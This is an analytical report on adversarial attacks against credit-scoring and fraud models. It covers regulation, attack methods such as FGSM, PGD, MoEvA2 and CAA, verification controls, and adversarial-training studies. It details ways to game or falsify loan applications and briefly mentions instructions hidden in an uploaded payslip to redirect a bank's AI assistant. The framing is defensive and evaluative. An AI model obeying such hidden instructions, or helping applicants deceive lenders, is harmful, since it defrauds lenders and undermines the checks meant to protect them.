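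The catalogues rarely give an effect size, a measure of how much difference a control makes. Suppose 300 applicants a year get loans from the bank by inflating their income. A control that stops 200 of them and one that stops 30 would have the same entry in a catalogue, whatever each costs. A catalogue also doesn't show whether two controls that each stop 30 applicants are stopping the same 30. A lender that works down the list could spend its budget on several weak controls before it reaches a strong one.

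For query limits, OWASP recommends estimating how many queries an attack needs and then calculating how long the limit would delay it. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or a week. Vassilev and colleagues put black-box evasion at under 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 hours at the same rate. An attacker with ten accounts and a separate allowance for each could finish in under two hours. The calculation gives the length of the delay but not the attack's success rate, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone at the bank reads the alerts in the meantime.

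A bank can therefore reasonably use a catalogue to find candidate controls, but it needs measurements on scoring models like its own to choose between them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The catalogues are voluntary for a private lender, but the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law. It is unusual in naming attacks on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

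The Article names evasion and poisoning. Membership inference and model extraction fit under "confidentiality attacks", a term it lists but doesn't define. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That requirement seems to cover an instruction hidden in a payslip.

Annex III of the Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, and exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair refusals, but fraud detectors constantly face attackers, who are more determined than those targeting scoring models. Because this part of Annex III doesn't bring fraud detectors under Article 15, banks have to protect them for their own reasons.

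The provider must meet Article 15. This is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank built its own scoring model, so it is the model's provider. Its assistant is not on the high-risk list as long as it only answers customers' questions. But if loan officers rely on its payslip summaries to judge whether someone can repay, the bank will find it harder to argue that the assistant plays no part in evaluating creditworthiness.

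Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring. The binding date depends on the amended text, so a lender should check the current consolidated version of the Act before planning around either date.

Article 15 doesn't prescribe particular controls. Companies don't have to use adversarial training, and using it wouldn't be enough if the model remained easy to fool. OWASP describes the Act as based on outcomes, unlike standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which focus on controls. It advises companies to add processes that show they have reduced the risk sufficiently. A completed checklist is weak evidence of that. A record of the model's AUC before and after a simulated attack would be considerably better, though few of the catalogues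 explain how to produce one.

OWASP also warns against using the law as the only guide, because many rules address harm to individuals and society rather than harm to the business, such as the loss of company secrets. A competitor who copies the scoring model hurts the bank but hardly affects its applicants, so the bank shouldn't rely on the Act to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### Guidance in the United States and Singapore

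US banking supervisors approach the subject through model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The approach goes back to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under this guidance, a bank should document its models, have competent people who didn't build them challenge their assumptions, and compare predictions with outcomes after deployment.

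SR 11-7 predates most research on adversarial examples and doesn't name evasion or poisoning, but its methods can still expose them. For example, a reviewer who measures how far a credit score moves when declared income rises by 10% is doing a simple test for evasion, even if the bank records it as a sensitivity analysis. Supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law, and examiners can't penalise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if they find the bank's practices unsafe or unsound. Supervisors can replace guidance without new legislation, so a bank should confirm which version is current.

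The US Treasury has backed a more specific document, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to financial firms and turns it into control objectives. It is also voluntary, but lenders must by law tell applicants why they were refused, which limits how much they can hide from an attacker.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. They would make boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk. Each institution would also have to keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls in proportion throughout the system's life. The Authority's guidelines are not law, and breaching one is not in itself an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect the Authority's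 assessment of its overall risk.

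## Manipulated loan applications and the checks that limit them

Applicants can look like safer borrowers by misstating a fact, by changing a fact without becoming more likely to repay, or by improving their finances. A lender wants to reward only the improvement, but all three can give its scoring model the same inputs.

### Lying, gaming and improving

Card utilisation is the share of a borrower's credit-card limit that is in use, and lenders treat a high share as a warning sign. Suppose an applicant's utilisation is 60% and she wants the lender to see 50%. If the form asks for the figure, she can enter 50%. If the lender gets it from a credit bureau, she can borrow from her brother just before the bureau's monthly reading, pay down the card, and draw on it again a week later to repay him. The bureau's 50% is then correct, but she owes as much as before. She can also spend a year paying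 off the debt, which reduces what she owes as well as her utilisation.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use the word gaming for manoeuvres like the one with the brother, which break no rule but give an unintended advantage. They model it as a game with two players. The lender publishes a rule $f$, which returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An applicant whose true data are $x$ sees the rule and may change her data to $\Delta(x)$, at a cost of $c(x, \Delta(x))$. The correct decision for her is $h(x)$. The payoffs are

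$$\text{lender: } P\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big] \qquad \text{applicant: } E\big[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))\big]$$

An approval is worth 2 more to the applicant than a refusal, so she changes her data only if she can get approved at a cost below 2.

The lender's payoff compares its decision with the correct decision for the applicant's original data. That suits lies and gaming, which don't change her chance of repaying. It doesn't suit a year spent paying off debt, because her finances have changed and the correct decision may have changed too. If it has, approving her is not a mistake, so the change in her data is not an attack. A lender that applied the game to every change in an applicant's data would treat people who had paid off their debts as cheats.

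Many lenders keep their models secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from the decisions.

### How an attack chooses its changes

A lender much simpler than the bank shows how the standard attacks work. Its model has two inputs, card utilisation $u$ and income $v$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates the probability of default, $p$, from

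$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.85 + 3u - 2v$$

The left side is the log-odds of default, which is zero when $p$ is 0.5. The lender refuses anyone whose $p$ is 0.5 or above. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.6 and an income of 0.3 has log-odds of 0.35, or a default probability of 0.587, so the lender refuses her.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), changes every input at once:

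$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each feature of $x$, and sgn keeps only the sign of each change. Every feature therefore moves by the same amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss. This makes an applicant who will default look safer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the applicant's utilisation falls to 0.5 and her income rises to 0.4. Her log-odds of default drop to −0.15 and her probability of default to 0.463, so the lender approves her.

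Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one big one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe FGSM as a one-step version of the same search. Each step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the input back to the nearest point that $S$ permits. For a lender, $S$ is the most important part of the formula, because verification and consistency rules both work by shrinking it.

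PGD recalculates the gradient after every step, which helps when the gradient's direction changes with the inputs. The two-input model responds to utilisation and income in the same direction everywhere, so PGD with the same limit of 0.1 ends at the same point as FGSM. Niewzwaag and colleagues got the same result on real data when they attacked a logistic regression, which has the same form as the two-input model, fitted to loans from the US platform Lending Club. Either attack lowered its AUC from 0.904 to 0.862.

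DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest change that flips a decision. It treats the model as a straight-line formula near the current input, jumps to the closest point on the resulting boundary between approval and refusal, and repeats this until the decision changes. On the two-input model, one jump reaches the boundary by cutting utilisation by 0.081 and raising income by 0.054. Utilisation moves further because the model gives it more weight. The probability is then exactly 0.5, which still means refusal, so DeepFool moves about 2% further.

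An attack can lower a model's AUC without helping a dishonest applicant get a loan. When Niewzwaag and colleagues applied FGSM to all of the roughly 62,600 test applications, the number of predicted defaults from the logistic regression fell by 7%, from about 17,230 to 15,950. Salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes some values to their minimum or maximum at random, lowered the AUC by a similar amount but increased the number of predicted defaults. The resulting refusals would hurt honest customers and be of no use to a dishonest applicant.

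### Why image attacks produce impossible applicants

Early work on adversarial examples focused on images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have an image. The same attacks on a loan application tend to produce an applicant who couldn't exist.

One reason is that many inputs are categories. A model usually stores home ownership as a row of zeros with a single 1, so an attack that slightly changes each number can produce values such as 0.9 for tenant and 0.1 for homeowner, which match no real applicant.

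Other inputs depend on each other. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of the monthly instalment $I$, which follows from the loan amount $L$, the interest rate per month $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 without changing the amount, term or rate, the figures in the application are inconsistent.

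A model may also use figures that the lender calculates and the applicant never sees, such as the ratio of her debt to her income. She can change these only through the figures she declares. Declaring 10% more income, for example, lowers the ratio by about 9%. She can't edit the lender's own records at all. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives the amount someone has borrowed in the past as an example.

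Unlike the pixels in an image, the inputs to a loan application differ in how hard they are to change. An applicant can type a higher income in a second, but she needs someone else's agreement to move card debt to them, and she cannot make herself older. Using one $\varepsilon$ to limit changes to all inputs ignores these differences, and scaling the inputs by their maximum values can make this worse. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, the median income was $64,000 and the highest, before they removed implausible values, was $8.7 million. With income scaled by that maximum, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would have let every applicant add $870,000 to her income. With a maximum of $250,000, the limit would have been $25,000.

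Simonetto and colleagues found that ordinary PGD changed a neural network's decision on 22% of the risky Lending Club applications they tried, but none of the altered applications was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid application close to each invalid one. Either the solver found nothing close enough, or the repaired application no longer changed the model's decision.

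Much of the research on attacks against models that use tabular data doesn't fully account for the limits on how an attacker can change that data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also considered both valid formats and the links between features.

### Attacks that respect the constraints

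Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks that produce valid applications. C-PGD works like PGD but subtracts a penalty from the loss for every rule the application breaks, which pushes the search back toward valid values. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the real application, mutates and recombines the inputs the applicant can change, and keeps the versions that best lower the predicted risk, stay close to the original and obey the rules. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works on models built from decision trees.

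On the Lending Club data, C-PGD succeeded with 10% of applications. MoEvA2 succeeded with 97% against the neural network and 42% against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) later improved the gradient attack by adapting its step size and recalculating linked values after every step. The paper's combined attack, CAA, tries this fast method first and uses MoEvA2 where it fails. The table shows the percentage of risky Lending Club loans that five kinds of neural network still recognised as risky under attack.

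| Model | No attack | C-PGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |

A lender that had tested these models only with C-PGD would have concluded that all five were safe. STG, which held up best, learns to ignore inputs it doesn't need, which perhaps leaves an attacker fewer useful inputs to change. STG also had the highest or joint highest accuracy under CAA on the study's other three datasets, which cover phishing, hijacked computers and intensive care.

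The CAA figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The attack could change everything except 19 features that Lending Club controls, so it may well have altered records that a lender would normally get from a credit bureau. It could also make large changes. Its limit on total distance was 0.5, which would let the applicant in the two-input example cut her utilisation from 0.6 to 0.18 and raise her income from 0.3 to 0.58.

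The much milder results of Niewzwaag and colleagues call for caution for a different reason. Their undefended models have an AUC of about 0.90, while Simonetto and colleagues reached only 0.72 in 2021 with data from the same platform. The 2024 paper warns that most prepared versions of these data contain leakage, meaning inputs that give away the outcome. Leakage may explain the gap, although Niewzwaag and colleagues did remove one column to prevent it. If a model depends on a leaked input that the attack can't change, it will look more robust than it is.

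A lender can't assume that attackers don't know its rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) includes a procedure for learning the constraints from data, so someone with a file of similar loans could infer many of them. Its main attack searches for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes a model to make errors on many different inputs. One person could work out such a change and post it on a web forum for hundreds of applicants to copy.

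### Attackers with a budget

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong limit for tables. A fraudster doesn't care whether a change is small, only whether it is affordable. They give each change a price, add the prices up, and define the attack's utility as

$$\text{utility} = \text{gain} - \text{cost}$$

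The attacker goes ahead only if the utility exceeds a minimum. The algorithm looks for a good attack by repeatedly making the single change that lowers the model's score most per dollar.

The cost of an attack in dollars is a better measure of a control's value than distance is. Suppose that in the two-input example the applicant can declare any income for free, and that cutting her utilisation costs $20 per 0.1 in interest on a short-term loan. She'll leave her utilisation alone and add a little over 0.175 to her income, which gets her approved at no cost. If the lender starts asking for payslips and a convincing forgery costs $500, she'll instead cut her utilisation by 0.117 for about $23. The payslip check therefore raises the cost of an attack by about $23, the cost of her cheapest alternative, which a loan of several thousand dollars easily covers.

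Cartella and colleagues at Sony judge an attack by its risk of being caught, so their attacks avoid the fields that human reviewers check most often. In an experiment on German loan applications, each of their three attack methods got every risky application accepted. Avoiding the most-checked fields reduced the number of alterations a reviewer might notice by 64% with one method and 16% with the other two.

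They also had to correct the attack software, which assumed a cut-off of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score fell below that. The bank's cut-off is 0.15, so an attack that stopped at 0.49 would not help an applicant.

Only 13.6% of the altered transactions got through a fraud-detection system in live use. Attacks prepared on a substitute model are evidently much less effective against the real one, but about one success in seven may be enough for a gang that can submit hundreds of transactions.

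### Verifying income and identity

If the lender gets the applicant's income from her employer or the tax office, her own figure no longer matters. In the two-input example, $S$ then contains only changes to utilisation. Moving utilisation from 0.6 to 0.5 brings the log-odds to 0.05 and the probability to 0.512, and the lender refuses her, although the same effort got her approved when she could change both inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise treats highly audited fields as ones an attacker can't change.

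How well verification works in practice is much less clear. Niewzwaag and colleagues' data record whether Lending Club verified each borrower's income, but the attacks can change income whether or not it was verified, so the study doesn't measure the effect of verification. It does give a rough idea of how much it helps to prevent changes to some inputs. In a tuning run where PGD could change every input by up to 0.1, the AUC fell to 0.74. When it could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and utilisation, the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the model. Part of that difference isn't real protection, because the unrestricted attack included impossible applicants.

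Evidence is also harder to fake when it comes directly from an employer, a tax office or a bank. An applicant who uploads her own payslip can alter it, or add instructions for the assistant that reads it. None of these sources helps against gaming, because a gamed figure is accurate when it is checked. If the applicant has brought her credit utilisation down to 50%, the bureau will confirm that it was 50% on the day it looked.

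Unlike attacks on individual features, impersonation doesn't require changing any inputs. The fraudster applies in the name of someone with a good credit record, and the inputs are all true of that person. Consistency rules and a more robust model don't prevent this, so the lender has to verify the applicant's identity.

A lender can save money by verifying income only where it could change the outcome. The two-input lender approves anyone with a utilisation below 0.28 and refuses anyone at 0.95 or above, whatever their income, so it needs to check only the people in between. The bank would have to check more people, because it also uses the estimate to set the interest rate.

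### Consistency and plausibility rules

A consistency rule rejects applications whose details contradict each other. The lender can recalculate the instalment from the amount, rate and term, or compare declared income with the salary payments in a bank statement. The rules used by Simonetto and colleagues would have rejected every application that ordinary PGD produced, but almost none of those that MoEvA2 produced against the neural network. Consistency rules require few resources, but they mainly catch careless attackers.

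Simonetto and colleagues also propose building more relationships into the model's inputs, so that an attacker has more rules to satisfy. They report that this works as well as retraining the model on manipulated applications, although MoEvA2 still had an 85% success rate on the loan data after such retraining.

Plausibility rules limit how far an applicant can change a value. Suppose the two-input lender queries any income above 0.35 for the applicant's occupation. She can then raise her stated income by only 0.05, which leaves her at 0.562 and isn't enough to get the loan. If she also cuts her utilisation to 0.5, she reaches 0.488 and gets it.

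These rules also flag honest people with unusual finances, such as a saleswoman who had an exceptional year. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants inflate their income, and a rule flags 60% of them along with 4% of everyone else. It flags 180 cheats and 388 honest applicants, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are honest. This may be acceptable if the lender responds by asking for a payslip, but refusing them all automatically would turn away more honest applicants than cheats.

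### Dropping inputs and fixing their direction

The lender can also remove an input that applicants can easily fake. This prevents anyone from using that input to manipulate the score, but the model loses any predictive information the input provided.

Kireev and colleagues measured this loss by blanking out every input an attacker could change. On data from the lender Home Credit, they counted 28 of 33 inputs as changeable, and accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.556. Guessing at random scores 0.501, so the model lost about 70% of its advantage over chance. On a set of card transactions with only three changeable inputs, accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.685. In detecting automated Twitter accounts, accuracy barely fell, from 0.775 to 0.773.

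The Home Credit figure is an extreme case, since no lender would drop 28 inputs at once. Better candidates for removal are inputs that are easy to fake and only weakly related to risk. Length of employment may be one. In the Lending Club data of Niewzwaag and colleagues, 18.4% of borrowers with ten or more years in their job failed to repay, compared with 20.7% of those with less than a year. The researchers left it out of their models because the association was weak. If the bank's own data look similar, it could drop the field with little loss of accuracy, and the applicant who adds two years to her time in her job would gain nothing.

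Income is a harder input to drop. An honest applicant with a high utilisation of 0.7 and a high income of 0.8 scores 0.413 on the two-input model, and the lender approves her. If the lender ignored incomes and treated everyone's as 0.3, she would score 0.657.

A monotonic constraint lets a model's estimate move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a higher income may lower the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Flexible models sometimes learn quirks, such as rating an income of $4,900 a month as safer than $5,000, which the constraint prevents. It also protects honest applicants from scoring worse because they earn more.

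A monotonic constraint does not protect against inflated incomes. The two-input model already satisfies the constraint, and the attack on it still worked. Monotonic constraints are useful when the changes that are easiest for an attacker to make either increase his predicted risk or leave it unchanged. In lending, the easiest change is to declare a higher income, which has to lower the predicted risk in any sensible model.

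### What honest applicants pay

Another response, suggested by Hardt and colleagues, is to expect gaming and raise the approval threshold so that, as far as possible, only people who deserve approval can justify the effort or money needed to reach it. Their method efficiently computes a nearly optimal rule when that effort or money follows a simple formula, such as a fixed amount for each unit of improvement. In general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

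If every applicant to the two-input lender can lower her log-odds by 0.5, the lender can move its cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to 0.378. It then refuses the applicant who manipulated her way to 0.463. It also refuses an honest applicant with a true estimate of 0.45, unless she manipulates her figures too.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden as the expected cost that people who deserve approval must bear to get it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases this burden.

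The proof concerns stricter decision rules. Verification can do better because it changes how much effort honest and dishonest applicants must make. An employee with a genuine payslip can upload it in five minutes, while a liar has to forge one. But this only helps if honest applicants have the evidence. A cleaner paid in cash by several clients may find it as hard to prove her real income as someone else would to prove an invented one.

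People with thin files, meaning little or no credit history, are especially exposed to harm from these controls. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that roughly 11% of US adults have no credit record or one too limited to score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected. Neither their experiments nor those of Kireev and colleagues measure how a control affects this group, but it would probably make credit harder to get. Someone who has never had a credit card has no utilisation to report, so the two-input lender could assess only her income. If it drops income because it is too easy to fake, it has no basis for approving her. If it requires documents she can't supply, it will refuse her however likely she is to repay.

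## Adversarial training of credit and fraud models

Verification, consistency rules and dropping inputs all limit which false values can influence a lending decision. Adversarial training changes the scoring model so that false values that still get through move the score less. During training, the lender alters applications to fool the model and corrects the model's mistakes on them.

### The objective and the training loop

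Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on past loans. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done his worst to each loan:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an application, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change from the set $S$ of changes the attacker can make. Mądry and colleagues use this formulation in their paper on PGD. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the current model most wrong. The outer minimization finds the model that does best against such attacks. The label stays the same because an applicant who was going to default will still default after she adds 8% to her declared income.

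Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so trainers approximate it with a loop:

1. Take a small batch of past loans with their outcomes.
2. Hold the model fixed and run an attack such as PGD on the loans in the batch, within the limits of $S$. A lender can restrict this to loans that defaulted, since making a good borrower look safer causes no error.
3. Compute the loss on the altered loans, using the true outcomes as labels.
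4. Adjust $\theta$ slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted model from scratch.

The fresh attack in step 5 greatly increases the computation needed for training. PGD with 40 steps needs 40 gradient calculations for every parameter update, so training takes roughly 40 times as much computation. That is a serious burden for a large image model but usually manageable for a scoring model with a few dozen inputs.

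For logistic regression the inner problem has an exact answer, which shows what the training does. Suppose a defaulter's log-odds of default are $z$, the model gives input $j$ the weight $w_j$, and she can move each input in the mutable set $M$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The lowest log-odds she can reach are

$$z - \varepsilon \sum_{j\in M} |w_j|$$

An attacker benefits only from the weight a model places on inputs that applicants can change, so adversarial training reduces the model's reliance on those inputs.

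Suppose the two-input lender, whose model gives log-odds of $-0.85 + 3u - 2v$ for utilisation $u$ and income $v$, gets utilisation from a credit bureau but relies on applicants to report their own income. Adversarial training halves the weight on income from 2 to 1 and changes the constant to −1.15, so scores stay the same for applicants with an income of 0.3. For an applicant with a utilisation of 0.6 and an income of 0.3, the extra income needed for approval rises from just over 0.175 to just over 0.35.

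After adversarial training, the estimated probability of default for the honest applicant with a utilisation of 0.7 and an income of 0.8 rises from 0.413 to 0.537, and the lender now refuses her. Adversarial training reduces clean performance through refusals like this one.

### Mixing attacked records into the data

A variant without the loop requires less computation. The trainer attacks a finished model once, adds the altered records to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. This takes little more than two ordinary training runs and works with any kind of model.

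This method is weak because the altered records are tailored to the old model. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, point out that an adversarial example made before training is probably very different from one made afterwards. If the new model gives less weight to income, an attacker will exaggerate something else, and the training data may contain no examples of that. Mixing clean and altered records does no harm if the trainer keeps making new altered records as the model changes.

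### Tree models and card fraud

Many lenders and fraud teams use ensembles of decision trees, which often beat neural networks on tabular data. A tree asks a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds $50,000, so its output stays flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. The gradient with respect to income is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. (The "gradient" in gradient boosting, a common way to build such ensembles, measures how the loss responds to the model's output and is no help in attacking its inputs.)

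Both the attack and the model update therefore have to change. The attack becomes a search that tries different values and keeps those that lower the score. The trainer updates the model by adding trees that correct its errors on the altered records.

Melo and colleagues built such a loop at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. They used about 34 million online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and a model with around 250 features that experts had designed for a working system.

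The main difficulty was that a fraudster controls the raw transaction (its amount, time, card and apparent location), while the model receives summaries, such as the number of times someone used the card in the last 24 hours. If an attack changes that count directly from 5 to 12, it has to find several other transactions that could have happened at different times. Moving those would alter still more counts, so the result may not match any possible transaction history.

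The researchers therefore let the attack change only the raw transaction and then carried the change through to the features, a step they call attack propagation. Some features are easy to update exactly. For example, if a card's spending in the last hour, including the current purchase, is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts that purchase from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150.

Changing a transaction's time is harder to handle, because different transactions then fall inside the window. For busy groups, such as a month of sales at a large shop, the researchers looked up the average value at the new time. For sparse groups, such as one card's purchases, they trained a separate model to predict the new value. They discarded features they couldn't estimate well, with no significant loss of performance.

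After interviewing fraud experts, they also assigned each change a cost, on a scale where making every change in full costs 100. Disguising the network costs 3, faking the location 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a different card 49. The attacker has a fixed budget. The best search method was greedy. It tries every feature, makes the single most useful change and repeats. Even 500 rounds of random guessing fooled the undefended model in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the budget.

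In the training loop, the researchers altered 5% of the fraudulent transactions, added trees until performance stopped improving, and then attacked the updated model again. They measured performance by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the model wrongly flags at most 1% of legitimate transactions, because a fraud team can't investigate more alerts than that. On this measure, moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive attacks reduced it to the level of random guessing. The adversarially trained models performed far better under attack.

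Adversarial training reduced performance on clean data by 4% to 7%, with the largest loss for models trained against the most aggressive attacks. Training with a larger attack budget didn't always give more protection. A model trained with a budget of 30, too small for an attacker to change cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. A lender that expects applicants to exaggerate slightly should probably train its model against slight exaggeration.

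This is fairly good evidence, even though it is three years old and concerns fraud, because the researchers used real transactions and ran new attacks against each updated model. But they trained and tested with the same search method, and they call their prices illustrative. They left white-box attacks for later work, and the company's data is private, so nobody outside it can check the results.

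Melo and colleagues also state that a model can perform at most as well under attack as on clean data, because their search never keeps a change that makes a fraud easier to detect. The same should hold for any competent attacker, who can always leave the data alone, so the rule is useful for judging other studies.

### The Twente experiment

The study by Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente is the most detailed test of adversarial training on loan data so far. They started with 396,030 Lending Club loans and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared logistic regression, a neural network with three layers of 150 units, and a transformer (a design best known from language models) adapted for tabular data.

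The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. They could alter only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, utilisation, loan purpose and zip code. For each kind of model, the researchers trained one version on clean data and four on a mixture of 80% clean records and 20% records altered by one of the attacks. For a sixth version, the altered records came from a combination of the attacks. They tested every version on clean data and on all four attacks, which gave 90 results. The table shows the transformer's AUC in nine of them.

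| Training data | Clean test | FGSM test | Salt-and-pepper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Clean and FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.858 |
| Clean and mixed attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.875 |

Protection carried over almost completely between FGSM and PGD, which use the same gradients. The FGSM-trained transformer scored 0.980 against both. Against DeepFool it scored 0.894, compared with 0.856 for the undefended model. Against salt-and-pepper noise it did slightly worse than the undefended model.

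Training on the noise didn't help against FGSM either. Even against the noise itself, it only raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.879, reversing a little over a third of the drop the noise had caused. A lender that trained and tested against the same attack would greatly overestimate its model's robustness.

The researchers recommend mixed training for lenders that don't know which attack to expect. It had no obvious drawback for the transformer in these tests, but it gave the neural network less protection against FGSM than training on FGSM alone, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.952.

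On clean data, adversarial training never lowered the AUC by more than 0.006 for any of the three kinds of model. AUC is a better guide here than accuracy. About 80% of borrowers repay, so a model that approved everybody would be right about 80% of the time, and a model can gain accuracy just by flagging fewer people. The accuracy of the FGSM-trained transformer rose from 0.824 to 0.846, and the researchers conclude that the trade-off is sometimes favourable, but this model also predicted fewer defaults than the clean-trained one (about 14,200, compared with 17,400).

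### Why cheating lowers the applicant's chances

The FGSM-trained transformer has an AUC of 0.901 when defaulters tell the truth and 0.980 when they manipulate their applications. It catches 68% of defaulters in the first case and 94% in the second. About 12,300 loans in each test defaulted, so manipulation gets roughly 3,200 more of these applicants refused. Applicants would have no sensible reason to use such an attack, and the result breaks the rule that a model can't perform better under attack than on clean data.

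Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute the anomaly to the fixed size of the attacks' changes. FGSM and PGD shift the mutable inputs by a set amount, 0.1 on the model's scale, and a model trained on such records learns to recognise the shift. The team regards the smaller gains from DeepFool training as genuine hardening because DeepFool's changes have no fixed size.

Their explanation is probably right, but recognising the shift helps this much only because the manipulated applications in these tests all belong to defaulters. The undefended transformer approved 84.0% of repayers on the clean test and exactly the same share under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, so the attacks almost certainly left repayers' applications unchanged. A model that detects manipulation can therefore identify defaulters from that alone. In real life, plenty of people who exaggerate their income go on to repay, and this model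 might well refuse them.

The model can plausibly detect the shift because its inputs include the interest rate and risk grade, which Lending Club based on the borrower's original finances and which the attack can't change. A poor grade is unusual alongside healthy income and card balances, and a flexible model can learn that this combination predicts default.

The other possible cause is that the researchers attacked the wrong model. They don't state whether they recomputed the attacks against each defended version, but for logistic regression the reported AUCs indicate that they did not. An FGSM attack computed against a logistic regression moves each input against the sign of its weight, so it can only lower a defaulter's estimated risk. If every defaulter's score falls or stays the same and no repayer's score changes, the AUC cannot rise. Yet the AUC of the FGSM-trained logistic regression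 rose from 0.898 on clean data to 0.947 under FGSM.

The altered applications in that test therefore can't have come from a correct attack on the defended model. Most likely the researchers computed them against the clean-trained model and reused them. The same almost certainly applies to the transformer, since 40 steps of PGD would hardly move thousands of applications in the wrong direction. Even the DeepFool-trained transformer breaks the rule slightly, scoring 0.907 under DeepFool and 0.903 on clean data, so some of its hardening may also come from recognizing the altered applications.

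The 0.980 figure shows that a model can learn to detect a known manipulation if the people using it don't adapt. For example, if a web forum post explains how to beat the bank's current model, the bank can train the next version on applications altered that way and catch applicants who keep using the method.

But 0.980 doesn't measure robustness against an applicant who knows about the defence. She can at least answer truthfully, which limits the model's AUC to 0.901, and a new attack would probably lower it further. Nobody has published a test of such an attack on this model, so how much further is unknown.

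### The suspicious zip codes

Leakage may also explain why the clean AUC, at about 0.90, is so much higher than in other studies of Lending Club loans. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports 0.689 for a decision tree on 2.26 million Lending Club loans, although that tree is a very simple model with only eight end points. The same paper shows that adding a single column, the total amount the borrower has paid back, makes accuracies above 90% possible, but nobody knows that amount when the application arrives.

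The zip code is the most likely source of the problem in the Twente data. A programming exercise called *Keras API Project* appears to use the same file, with 396,030 loans and matching numbers of missing values. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, a copy of the course material, describes the file as a "special version" of the Lending Club data with extra work for students.
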